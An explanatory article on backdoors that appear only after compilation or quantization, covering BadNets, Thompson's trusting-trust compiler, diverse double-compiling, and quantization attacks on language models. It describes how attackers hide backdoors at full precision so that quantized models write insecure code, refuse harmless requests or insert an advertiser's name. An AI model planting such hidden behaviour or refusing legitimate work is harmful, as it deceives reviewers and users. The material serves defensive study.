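# Backdoors inserted by neural network compilers and deployment toolchains

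## How a trained network becomes a running program

A neural network compiler turns a trained neural network into optimized code for particular hardware, roughly as an ordinary compiler turns C into machine code. Engineers design and train networks in a framework such as PyTorch, which suits experiments but often runs more slowly than the hardware allows. Before deploying a network in a phone app or on a server, they typically convert it, often compress it, and compile it with a tool such as Apache TVM, torch.compile, ONNX Runtime or NVIDIA's TensorRT. The source model is the network before compilation. It consists of weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and a computation graph, which describes the operations and the data that pass between them. The compiled model is the program that the compiler produces and the hardware runs.

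Reviewers usually inspect the source model, but a backdoor, meaning hidden behavior that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, can first appear in the compiled model. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a small network that sorts photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, into ten classes. The source model classified 87.81% of the test photographs correctly, and 86.72% when a small patch was added to the top-left corner of each. With the patch, it chose the attacker's class 10.73% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Four published backdoor detectors did not flag it. The researchers then compiled the model for an Intel processor with the official, unmodified torch.compile. The compiled model chose the attacker's class for every photograph with the patch. On photographs without it, the two models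 agreed 99.99% of the time, so an engineer who compared them on ordinary images would have had almost no reason to suspect a backdoor.

Nobody retrained the network or edited its weights between the two measurements. The difference came from the translation itself.

### From PyTorch to machine code

*IRModule*, a beginner's tutorial for the Apache TVM compiler, uses a very small image classifier. The network takes 784 numbers, enough for a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, passes them through a layer of 256 units, and produces ten outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9 if used to read handwriting. The tutorial leaves the weights random, but a trained digit classifier of the same shape would go through the same compilation steps.

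Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights *w* and adds a second set of learned numbers, the biases *b*. Between the two layers stands an activation function, a simple nonlinear step applied to every number separately. Here it is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The first layer and its ReLU together compute

*a* = max(0, *wx* + *b*),

where *x* is the image. The ten numbers that leave the last layer are the logits, the scores of the ten possible answers, and the highest logit becomes the prediction. Counting the biases, the network has 203,530 learned numbers.

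In PyTorch, the whole network is three lines: a linear layer, a ReLU, and another linear layer. An engineer can run those lines directly, and the framework will carry out each operation and write its result to memory before starting the next. This is called eager execution, and it doesn't involve a compiler.

Compilation begins when the compiler's frontend translates the model into an intermediate representation (IR), a form between the original graph and machine code. There are usually several IRs. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a graph IR, an operator IR and a backend IR, each closer to the hardware than the one before. Converting a model from one IR to the next is called lowering.

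In TVM's graph IR, the digit reader becomes seven operations: two matrix multiplications, two additions, two transpositions of the weight tables, and the ReLU. A reviewer could still match them against the PyTorch code by eye. At this level, the compiler tries to reduce the work the program does when it runs. Constant folding computes in advance whatever does not depend on the input. Operator fusion merges neighboring operations, so that adding the biases and applying ReLU, for example, happen in one pass without storing the intermediate result in memory. *Deep Learning Compilers* (Wen, Wang and Jiao, 2026) compared eager execution with torch.compile on an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU). A chain of simple operations ran 8.21 times faster after compilation. An attention block, the central component of a language model, did not speed up at all, because nearly all its time went into routines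 that experts had already tuned.

The operator IR specifies how each operation is computed. TVM replaces the seven operations with calls to seven small functions made of loops. The first matrix multiplication, a single line in the graph, becomes a loop over 256 units. For each unit, an inner loop multiplies each of the 784 inputs by its weight and adds the product to a running total. The loops set an order of addition, which the graph IR does not specify. The compiler can then rearrange the loops, splitting them into blocks that fit the processor's fast memory or spreading them over many threads.

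The backend IR is the input language of another compiler. TVM produces LLVM IR for ordinary processors and can produce CUDA C for NVIDIA's GPUs, and the LLVM or CUDA tools turn these into machine code. TVM can also use vendors' libraries, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS, for parts of the graph, so some of the code that runs may never have been in TVM's own loops. Apache TVM's *Design and Architecture* defines a transformation as a step to another "functionally equivalent or approximately equivalent" module, and gives quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits, as an example of the approximate kind. Even the steps that count as equivalent are mathematically equivalent but only nearly so when run on a chip, as the arithmetic below will show.

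The timing of compilation varies and affects what anyone can inspect. In ahead-of-time compilation, the developer compiles the model before shipping it. PyTorch's *AOTInductor* (2025), for instance, turns an exported model into a shared library that a server can load without Python. A just-in-time compiler works on the machine where the model runs, when the program first needs the code. A speaker at the Open Source Summit introduced torch.compile as a just-in-time compiler that works with existing PyTorch code. TorchDynamo captures the graph and TorchInductor generates the code, although PyTorch's *torch.compiler* (2023) also lists TensorRT, TVM and Intel's OpenVINO among the backends that can replace TorchInductor. Just-in-time compilation slows the first call, which took between 0.55 and 2.46 seconds in tests by Wen and colleagues, and may leave no compiled file for a reviewer to examine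 before deployment.

In the remaining arrangement, the program that executes the model, called a runtime, interprets the graph by reading its list of operations and calling a compiled routine, or kernel, for each. Systems often combine interpretation and compilation. TVM's present runtime, for example, interprets four instructions (call, return, jump and a conditional) and leaves all the mathematics to compiled kernels. An interpreted graph is easier for a defender to inspect. In the version of TVM that Clifford and colleagues used, the graph could be distributed as a readable JSON file, where any extra operation would be visible. The same model compiled ahead of time was one block of machine code, from which it is much harder to reconstruct the graph.

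### Backdoors in the weights

The first backdoors in neural networks were inserted during training, not by compilers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The customer specifies the computation graph, receives the weights, and tests the network on held-out images. The dishonest trainer wants a network that passes this test but gives a wrong answer whenever the input contains a trigger, the feature that activates the backdoor.

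Gu and colleagues used the weights of the network the customer had ordered for both its normal task and the backdoor, because the customer would notice if they added a second, small network to detect the trigger and overrule the main one. They copied a share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, labeled the copies with the answer the attacker wanted, and trained the network on the originals and the copies together.

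For a network that reads digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner. The researchers tried the single pixel with all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. Errors on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over a network without the backdoor, which was right 99.5% of the time. On images with the trigger, the network gave the attacker's digit at least 99.91% of the time. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs for which a model gives the attacker's output. The customer's check misses the backdoor because none of the held-back images contains the trigger.

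The better-known experiment used American road signs. The backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs as speed limit signs when the signs had a sticker the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower). The researchers also put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. Retraining did not reliably remove the backdoor. After the researchers retrained a backdoored network from American to Swedish signs, using only clean images, it correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger.

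A backdoor of this kind leaves traces in the network. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of the digit reader that had specialized in the trigger, and three groups of neurons in a road sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. Much of the later work on detection looks for traces like these or for their effects. In the survey of defenses by Clifford and colleagues, almost all of the methods examine the training data, the weights or the graph, or feed inputs to the model and study its outputs. The four detectors in the opening case (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) all scanned the source model. The source model is easier to analyze because a compiled model is typically a stripped binary that can't compute gradients, which many analyses need. But if the source model ignores the trigger, even a good detector has no misbehavior to find there.

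### Why the compiled model calculates differently

Computers store most numbers in neural networks in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. The common 32-bit format uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits, which gives about seven decimal digits. Nearly every operation has to round its result to fit.

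Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an AI company's article on why large language models (LLMs) give varying answers, explains the effect with an imaginary machine that keeps three decimal digits. On such a machine, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because there is no room for the rest of 1253.4. Now let the machine add 1230, 4 and 4, rounding to the nearest number it can hold:

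(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230 + 4 = 1230

1230 + (4 + 4) = 1230 + 8 = 1240

The top line adds each 4 separately, and rounding removes it. The bottom line adds the two 4s first, and their sum is large enough to change the rounded total. Neither order can give the exact answer, 1238. Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*). Real formats behave the same way, but the differences appear in later digits. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

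Each unit in the first layer of the digit reader adds up 784 products, and the order of addition can change the rounded result. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor may add them from end to end, while a GPU splits the sum over thousands of parallel lanes and then combines the partial sums. They also describe differences in how chips compute *a* × *b* + *c*. Many chips have a single instruction for it that rounds once, whereas a multiplication followed by an addition rounds twice, and compilers choose between the two. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the vendor library cuBLAS picks among many matrix routines by the type of chip and the shape of the matrices, and different routines can group the additions differently. The model's author does not fix the order of addition,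 which *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) attributes jointly to the hardware and the runtime.

Optimizing the graph has similar effects. Chen and colleagues give a two-operation model that computes ((0.1*x* + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0. TVM folds the constants and fuses the operations, leaving 0.1*x* + 0.2. The two expressions are algebraically equal, but the chip rounds fewer times and at different points when it computes the second.

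The resulting numerical deviation, the difference between two runs of the same model, is tiny. Across five test networks in 32-bit arithmetic, Wen and colleagues found that the largest gap between eager execution and torch.compile ranged from about 0.0000002 to 0.00005. A gap this small changes a prediction only if the two highest logits are nearly equal or if something inside the network magnifies it. Neither is likely for an honestly trained model and an ordinary photograph, so engineers had fair reason to treat the deviation as harmless.

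The deviation is generally the same each time the same compiled program runs on the same hardware with the same input. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same result down to the last bit. Some GPU routines vary from run to run, but most of those in a neural network's forward calculation do not. Anyone with a copy of the compiler and a similar chip can therefore measure the deviation in advance, and the popular compilers are free to download.

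### Malicious tool or malicious model

A clean source model can thus turn into a backdoored program in two ways, and they call for different attackers.

In one kind of attack, the model's developers are honest, but the attacker controls all or part of the compiler. Clifford and colleagues demonstrated this with a modified copy of TVM that adds a backdoor to the models it compiles. Because the compiler rewrites the graph after the model has been reviewed, it can attach a separate trigger detector without changing the weights. Gu and colleagues had to rule out this option for the malicious trainer in *BadNets*.

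The other is a malicious model compiled by an uncompromised tool, as in the CIFAR-10 case. The attacker publishes a model with weights chosen so that the compiler's ordinary rounding activates the backdoor, and never touches the victim's compiler. The source model is clean only in the sense that it behaves normally and passes every test that people run on it before compilation, since the attacker designed it to misbehave afterward.

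Which checks can work depends on whether the compiler or the model is malicious. A line-by-line audit of the compiler's source code could expose a malicious compiler, provided that the compiler in use was built from that source. If the model is malicious, the same audit would find nothing wrong, because the compiler is doing what its developers intended. Switching to a trustworthy compiler removes the threat from a malicious one, but the replacement may still activate a backdoor in a malicious model. Comparing the source and compiled models on ordinary test images is a weak check in both cases, because the backdoor has almost no visible effect without the trigger.

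## 1974 to 2009: compilers that insert what the source code does not contain

Rebuilding a compiler from its audited source code does not guarantee that the new compiler matches the audit, because the rebuild requires an existing compiler, and a corrupt one can corrupt its replacement. Researchers identified this problem in ordinary compilers decades before anyone wrote a neural network compiler. It also applies to TVM and similar tools, because they are themselves built with other compilers.

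### The Multics trapdoor

In 1974 the US Air Force published a security evaluation of Multics, an operating system that let many users share one large computer. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who wrote the evaluation, wanted to know whether an attacker could plant a trapdoor (an older word for a backdoor) and have the manufacturer deliver it to customers. They put a harmless one, which changing one instruction would have made dangerous, into the development system at MIT. As Karger and Schell recounted in *Thirty Years Later* (2002), the manufacturer, Honeywell, shipped it to a Multics computer in the Pentagon. The published evaluation contained a hint about the trapdoor, but nobody found it until roughly a year later, when an odd error message turned up during an audit at General Motors.

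The trapdoors in the evaluation were patches to binaries, the files of machine code that the computer runs. Such a patch leaves no trace in the source code, but recompiling the program removes it. The evaluation therefore suggested that customers recompile the system themselves, and the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source code so that they could.

Karger and Schell also described how to defeat this precaution. The core of Multics was largely written in the programming language PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. An attacker could alter the compiler to add a trapdoor whenever it compiled a module of the operating system's core. The altered compiler could also detect when it was compiling its own source code and make the same alteration in the new compiler. Customers who recompiled everything would then reinstall the trapdoors, even though the source code contained none.

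They judged this one practical but did not build it. The idea still influenced US government policy. The highest class in the government's later criteria for secure computer systems required developers to generate new versions with a compiler kept under strict control.

### Thompson's three stages

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, read about the idea and built it. He explained how he did it in his Turing Award lecture. In the printed version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), he credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers for a better reference. Karger and Schell sent him a copy of their evaluation.

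The lecture starts with a puzzle from his college days, which was to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. A program can't simply contain its whole text in quotation marks, because the quotation would have to contain itself. The solution is to store part of the text once and use it twice, as in this English instruction:

Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

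Following a self-reproducing instruction produces a copy of the instruction. Thompson's C version stores its text as a table of character codes, prints the table, and then uses the table to print the text. He pointed out that such a program can contain any amount of extra material, which it will also reproduce.

Thompson's next stage shows how a compiler can retain a fact that has been removed from its source code. C programmers write \n for the character that starts a new line, and the computer stores that character as a number. The C compiler is itself written in C, and the part that handles \n returns "\n". The number appears nowhere in the source, so each new compiler gets it from the binary of the previous one.

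Thompson showed how the number gets into the compiler's binary with the example of adding a new code, \v, for the vertical tab. If a programmer first writes "\v" in the compiler's source, the existing compiler rejects it because it doesn't recognize \v yet. So the programmer writes the character's number, 11, compiles the compiler and installs the result. The new binary can translate \v, so the programmer can replace 11 with "\v" in the source. From then on, the number exists only in binaries, and each binary compiles it into the next.

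The attack uses the same mechanism to pass on a backdoor. Thompson altered the C compiler so that it recognized the source code of login, the Unix program that checks passwords. When it compiled login, it added code that accepted one extra password of Thompson's choosing for any user. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this alteration, so Thompson added a second one, which recognized the source code of the compiler itself and inserted both alterations again. He needed the self-reproducing program for this step because the inserted code has to include a copy of itself.

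Thompson compiled the altered compiler source once, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler, and restored the original source. The source code of both login and the compiler was then clean. But anyone who rebuilt the compiler from its clean source still got a corrupted compiler, and anyone who then rebuilt login got a program that accepted Thompson's password.

### Thompson's code, run again

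For decades the lecture was the main evidence that this worked. In 2023 the programmer Russ Cox asked Thompson for the original code, got it, and ran it on a simulated Unix system of the period. Cox's *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023) dates the code to June 1975 at the latest. It consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. The code inserts extra text as the compiler reads the source file, a simpler method than the search for patterns deep inside the compiler that Cox had expected. He built a corrupted compiler, used it to rebuild both the compiler and login from clean source, and logged in to the most privileged account with Thompson's password. He also wrote a version for the modern Go compiler, and it too survived a rebuild from clean source.

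The honest compiler produced a 10,724-byte binary from the clean source, while the corrupted compiler produced a 12,918-byte binary from the same source. Only someone who had an honest binary to compare would notice the difference in size.

Thompson tried the attack on colleagues at Bell Labs by getting another group, known as PWB, to copy the corrupted compiler. According to Cox's account, which draws on several people's recollections, an early version had a bug, since fixed, that added one byte each time the compiler compiled itself. The PWB group noticed the growth and eventually got back to a clean compiler, although later writers often repeat that nobody detected the attack. Thompson said in 2023 that the group had broken the attack without finding out what it was, while John Mashey, a member of the group, has described discovering the backdoor.

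Thompson's moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and that no amount of checking source code would change this. His demonstration supports the point about source code, because a corrupt compiler binary can turn clean source into programs that contain a backdoor.

Thompson did not show that every check other than reading the source code must fail. The added code was in the binary, where a determined reader could in principle have found it, although Thompson reportedly altered the disassembler, the tool for reading machine code, to hide it. He said that the same trick would be harder still to detect in an assembler or a processor's microcode, but he demonstrated it only in a compiler. He also did not consider what would happen if the defender had a second compiler.

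### Diverse double-compiling

In a short online post in 1998, Henry Spencer suggested using a second compiler to test whether a compiler's binary corresponds to its published source code. David A. Wheeler, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, developed and tested the idea in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005).

Diverse double-compiling needs the compiler binary under test, its source code, and a different compiler that can compile that source, which Wheeler calls the trusted compiler. The trusted compiler first compiles the source into a new compiler, which then compiles the same source again. The tester compares this second result with the original binary, bit for bit. If the two files are identical, the binary contains nothing that the source does not account for.

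The files can be identical even though two C compilers almost never produce the same machine code from the same source, just as two neural network compilers need not produce the same logits to the last digit. Suppose that two compilers each compile a short program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. The two binaries will differ, but both will print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is machine code. The first stage produces a compiler whose own machine code is different but which does what the source code specifies. When this compiler processes a file, it should therefore produce the same output as an untampered copy of the compiler under test.

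As an example with invented sizes, suppose the published source is for an honest compiler whose binary is 1,000 bytes when it compiles itself. The trusted compiler produces bulkier code, so it compiles the same source to 1,400 bytes. The vendor ships either a clean binary or a corrupted one, which has 200 extra bytes of code to alter login and reinsert the alterations.

| Step | Vendor ships a clean compiler | Vendor ships a corrupted compiler |
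|---|---|---|
| Size of the shipped binary | 1,000 bytes | 1,200 bytes |
| Shipped compiler compiles its own source | 1,000 bytes, identical to the shipped binary | 1,200 bytes, identical to the shipped binary |
| Stage 1: trusted compiler compiles the source | 1,400 bytes | 1,400 bytes |
| Stage 2: the stage 1 result compiles the source | 1,000 bytes | 1,000 bytes |
| Stage 2 result compared with the shipped binary | Identical | Different |

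The second row shows why an ordinary rebuild does not help. Both compilers reproduce themselves exactly, and the corrupted one does so by reinserting the extra 200 bytes. Many projects, including GCC, use this kind of self-compilation test to find bugs, and a corrupted compiler can pass it. The two stages produce the clean binary that the user lacked. They work because the suspect binary never runs in either stage, so it cannot insert anything. The sizes are only illustrative, and a corrupted file of exactly 1,000 bytes would still fail the comparison.

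### What has to be true for the test to work

The compiler has to be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input. Many compilers are not, for trivial reasons. Some write the time of compilation into the output file, and the output of one version of a Java compiler depended on where its data was stored in memory. The tester also has to reproduce the original build settings.

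Independence is harder to establish. Wheeler counts the second compiler as "trusted" even if it contains a backdoor, as long as that backdoor doesn't affect these two compilations in a way that would hide the first. An attacker could defeat the test only by corrupting both compilers so that they inserted matching code. To make this unlikely, Wheeler recommends a compiler from a different organization, preferably one that the suspect compiler has never compiled. An old compiler on an old computer is better still, because its developers could hardly have planned for a program that did not exist yet. It can be slow and lack most features, since it only has to compile one program correctly. None of this proves that the second compiler lacks a matching backdoor. Wheeler compares the evidence to a legal case, and it gets stronger as testers repeat the procedure with more compilers.

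The two compilers must also give the same meaning to every language feature the source code relies on. A match does not show that the source is safe, because if the published source contains a backdoor, an honest build will contain it too, and the files will match. Wheeler describes a way to exploit this across several releases. The attacker inserts self-reproducing code into the source of one version, lets the vendor build it, and removes the code from the source of the next. A reviewer who reads only the latest source will find nothing, so Wheeler advises repeating the test for every release.

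The trusted compiler may be too slow, too expensive or too limited for daily work. More importantly, if people used it for everything, an attacker would need to corrupt only that compiler, whereas using it as a separate check forces the attacker to corrupt two.

### What the demonstrations found

Wheeler first tried the method on the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), with GCC as the trusted compiler. The files did not match, although he had built the copy of tcc himself and had good reason to think it clean. After much effort, he traced the mismatch to two ordinary bugs. The first, in the conversion of certain numbers, could make tcc generate incorrect code, but its only effect when tcc compiled itself was to make some instructions longer than necessary. The second involved a type of number that takes up 10 bytes but that tcc stored in 12, leaving whatever was already in memory in the other two. Programs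 normally ignore those two bytes, but they made the files differ. After Wheeler patched the source to avoid both bugs, the files were identical.

A mismatch means that at least one of the assumptions is false, but it doesn't prove an attack, and someone has to find out which one failed. This sensitivity is good for security, but it could make the test tedious to run on a compiler whose developers had never cared about exact reproduction.

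The tcc experiment contained no attack to detect, but Wheeler tested one in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. He used two small Lisp compilers, one correct and one corrupted, that the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk had written to study the problem. Both compiled an ordinary factorial function correctly, and both reproduced themselves from the clean source. Their results differed only on a special login program. Diverse double-compiling produced a file identical to the correct compiler and different from the corrupted one. The differences also showed what was wrong, because they included code that compared the input with the login program, a comparison that a correct compiler does not need.

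The dissertation also extends the method to compilers built by a different "parent" compiler, such as an older version of the same compiler. The first stage then compiles the parent's source, and the second compiles the source of the compiler under test. An automated theorem prover confirmed that, if the assumptions hold, the final file must equal the original binary.

Wheeler tested whether the method would work on a large compiler by trying it on GCC, which compiles much of the software on Linux systems. He had hoped to check the copy that came with Fedora, a popular version of Linux, but Fedora had not kept enough information about how it had built the file. He instead built his own copy of GCC 3.0.4 and used Intel's C compiler as the trusted one. Intel's compiler could not easily compile the three newer versions of GCC that he tried. After controlling for the name of the folder in which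 he had built GCC, which GCC stores in the binary, he applied the method successfully.

The GCC result shows that the test can work on a large compiler. It is weaker evidence that the test is practical, since Wheeler chose the version to suit the test, built the binary himself, and did not test the assembler, linker or operating system. The result also did not establish whether the compiler that Fedora's users had was clean. To check that, the people who release a compiler have to record exactly how they built it. A trusted organization could then test each release and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that passed, so that not everyone would need to repeat the work.

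### A corrupted compiler in the wild

In 2009, the year of Wheeler's dissertation, security researchers discovered Win32.Induc, a virus that infected installations of the compiler for the programming language Delphi. Every program compiled with an infected installation then carried the virus, so developers could pass it to their customers without writing any malicious code. Wheeler cites it as evidence that attacks on compilers were no longer only theoretical.

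Induc was much cruder than Thompson's design. Thompson's compiler recognized and altered only two programs, so almost nobody would ever have an altered file to examine. Induc inserted itself into every program the infected compiler built, which spread it widely but also gave virus scanners many copies to find. The most ingenious part of Thompson's scheme was that his alterations survived when someone rebuilt the compiler from clean source. Most programmers install a finished compiler, use it for years and never rebuild it, so an attacker can do plenty of damage without that feature.

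### Building up from a few hundred bytes

Diverse double-compiling checks the finished compiler but leaves its ancestry unchanged, while bootstrappable builds replace the ancestry. The copy of GCC on a typical computer comes from a long line of earlier compilers, most of them lost, and any of them could have passed on a backdoor. In *Bootstrapping a C compiler* (2018), James Fisher argues that people can rebuild this line from the beginning because it is finite. He imagines a project that starts with a tiny handwritten program that only turns typed digits into machine code. Programmers would use it to make a slightly more capable tool, and continue until they had a C compiler.

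The developers of Guix, a system for building and installing software, have since done this in practice. According to a comment in the online discussion *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler*, their chain starts from a seed of 357 bytes and a library called libguile, and Thompson's lecture was one of the motivations. A person can read 357 bytes of machine code and explain each one, which is not feasible for the binary of a modern compiler. The source code of every later step still needs a reviewer, and the processor that runs the seed could have a backdoor in its microcode, as Thompson warned. But no step in building such a compiler relies on an unexplained binary, so it would be a good candidate for the trusted compiler in Wheeler's test.

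## 2021 to 2025: backdoors activated by quantization or patched into deployed models

In 2021, several research groups built neural networks that behaved normally when inspected but had a working backdoor once deployed. Some exploited quantization, a routine compression step, which uncompromised tools performed normally. Others edited a model after a developer had packaged it in an app, or changed it in memory while it ran. None of these attacks required corrupting a compiler.

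Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, compared their attack to "time of check, time of use", an old class of software flaw in which an attacker changes a file after a program has checked it but before the program uses it. With quantization, the user makes the change without knowing what it will do.

### Why many models share one quantized version

Quantization typically cuts each weight from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so the network uses less memory and often runs faster. Fewer bits can represent fewer values, so quantization rounds each weight to the nearest one available. If only multiples of 0.1 were available, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 would become 0.3. An attacker can therefore move each full-precision weight anywhere within its rounding interval without changing the quantized model.

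Real tools derive the spacing from the weights. If the weights in a layer run from −1.28 to 1.28, the 256 values that 8 bits allow are about 0.01 apart. Four bits allow only 16 values, about 0.16 apart, which gives an attacker roughly 16 times as much room to adjust each weight.

Moving one weight within its interval barely affects the output, but moving many in a coordinated way can change the model's prediction. In a made-up example, a trigger consists of ten bright pixels, each of which adds its weight to the logit of the attacker's class. At full precision each weight is 0.26, so together they add 2.6. If the correct class has a logit of 2.8, the model answers correctly. Quantization rounds each weight to 0.3, so the pixels add 3.0 and the model predicts the attacker's class. The attacker chooses weights whose rounding errors add up, whereas in an honestly trained model some weights round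 up and others round down, so the errors largely cancel.

### Image models

At each training step, Tian and colleagues calculated the quantized version of the network's current weights. They trained the full-precision network to classify every image correctly, and the quantized version to assign any image containing a white square to the attacker's class. They tested this on three common networks and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, using PyTorch's 8-bit quantization. After quantization, the average attack success rate ranged from 73.9% to 99.9%. Before quantization, the networks correctly classified at least 91% of images with the white square.

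The method's results varied widely between training runs. For one network on CIFAR-10, the success rate over five runs averaged 80.0%, with a standard deviation of 37.2 percentage points. The researchers also hid backdoors that appeared after pruning, which compresses a network by deleting the weights that seem to matter least. When the attacker knew how much the user would prune, average success rates ranged from 89.5% to 99.4%.

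In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) used a similar joint training method and showed that it could also make a network lose its accuracy when quantized. One of their networks classified 93.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at full precision and 10.0%, no better than chance, at 8 bits. Their backdoors depended more on the number of bits. A ResNet18 network gave the attacker's answer for 11.3% of triggered images at full precision and 99.2% at 8 bits. For a VGG16 network, the rate rose only from 29.3% at full precision to 30.8% at 8 bits, but it reached 96.2% at 4 bits, where the intervals are much wider.

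Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, also tried joint training but could not get it to work reliably, because the two goals require conflicting changes to the same weights, so they pursued the goals separately. They first trained an ordinary backdoored network, much as Gu and colleagues had done in *BadNets*, and quantized it. They kept this quantized model, which contained the backdoor, fixed from then on.

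They then retrained the full-precision weights to classify triggered images correctly. Whenever an update pushed a weight out of its interval, they moved it back inside, a technique called projected gradient descent. They also held the spacing constant, since changing it would move all the intervals. This interval-constrained training removes the backdoor from the version a reviewer sees, but the weights still round to the malicious model.

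Ma and colleagues mainly targeted TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running networks on phones and small devices. They tested nine combinations of network and image dataset. Between 0.2% and 1.0% of images containing the trigger received the attacker's label before quantization, about the rate expected from ordinary errors, and between 98.8% and 100% did afterward. Accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of networks without a backdoor. The attack also worked against PyTorch Mobile. When the researchers reported the attack to Google, the TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting the software would not prevent it, because the general design of post-training quantization causes the problem.

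### Language models

Large language models gave attackers more potential victims, because many people download them from public sites such as Hugging Face and quantize them to fit on their own computers. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) applied interval-constrained training to models with one to seven billion parameters. They attacked three quantization methods that users can easily run themselves: LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. All three divide the weights into blocks and scale each block by its largest weight. The researchers froze that weight, which fixed the scale, and calculated an exact interval for each of the others. To make the attack on a single model work with all three methods, they kept each weight within the overlap of its three intervals.

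Quantization itself triggered the attacks, so the quantized model misbehaved on ordinary requests that contained no special word or pattern. Depending on the experiment, it wrote code with security holes, refused harmless requests with plausible excuses, or inserted the name McDonald's into its answers.

The calculation guarantees that the quantized model will be malicious, but the intervals may be too narrow to make the full-precision model behave well. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, has more large weights than StarCoder-1b, so its intervals were almost twice as wide. In the insecure code experiment, quantizing the attacked Phi-2 reduced the share of secure code by up to 80.1 percentage points, compared with 56.3 points for StarCoder-1b.

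The exact calculation does not work for the most popular methods in GGUF, the file format used by llama.cpp and Ollama. These methods, called k-quants, search for the scale and offset that minimize the rounding error over a group of weights, so changing one weight can alter how the others round. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) used a simpler rule that froze the weights with the most influence on the scale and let each of the others move only toward its own rounded value. A weight of 0.26 that rounds to 0.3, for example, could move between 0.26 and 0.3. Such a move reduces the error that k-quants minimize, so it usually leaves the quantized value unchanged. Some quantized values did change, but not enough to remove the malicious behavior.

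The table gives results from the 2024 attack on StarCoder-3b and Gemma-2b and the 2025 attack on Llama 3.1 8B. "Secure code" is the share of code samples in which an automatic scanner found no vulnerability.

| Measure | Model and quantization | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | StarCoder-3b, LLM.int8() | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
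| Refusals of harmless requests | Gemma-2b, FP4 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 39.1% |
| Answers naming McDonald's | Gemma-2b, FP4 | 0% | 0.1% | 74.7% |
| Secure code | Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit GGUF | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit GGUF | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers naming McDonald's | Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit GGUF | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

Before quantization, the attacked model scored better than the original in both secure code experiments. A user comparing published security scores could have had a reason to prefer the malicious model.

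A single Llama model could also carry the attack for nine k-quant types at once, although the results varied more, with 23.9% to 85.9% of answers naming McDonald's depending on the type. The attack worked only partly with two quantization methods outside GGUF, HQQ and GPTQ. It made a smaller model write insecure code but almost never made it insert the attacker's phrase.

GGUF's k-quants take more computation than the simpler methods, so users often download a model that a volunteer has already quantized instead of quantizing it themselves. A volunteer can therefore publish a malicious file without knowing it, and people who have never quantized a model can download it.

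Later attacks improved on the 2024 method. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) keeps the interval constraints but changes how the training adds and removes the harmful behavior. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared the two methods on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. After quantization, the 2024 method inserted the attacker's content into 37.8% of answers and the newer one into 99.3%. Another 2026 attack plants a few extremely large weights instead of using interval-constrained training. These weights stretch the scale so far that quantization rounds other weights to zero.

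### Removing the backdoor

Because the attack depends on where each weight lies within its interval, a defender can disrupt it by adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them. Ma and colleagues found that a small amount of noise moved many quantized weights to a neighboring value, such as from 54 to 53 or 55, and disabled the backdoor without noticeably reducing accuracy. Adding more noise partly restored the backdoor, apparently because it undid the retraining that had hidden the backdoor at full precision.

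The right amount of noise also worked well on a language model. In the 2024 experiments, it raised the share of secure code written by the 8-bit Phi-2 from 18.5% to 97.5%. Ten times as much noise reduced the quantized model's score on a programming test from 47.8% to 13.8%. The right amount depends on the model. In the later GGUF experiments, Llama 3.1 8B needed about a tenth as much noise as a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers found these levels only by trying several and measuring the results, so a defender who does not know what the attack does would have trouble choosing one.

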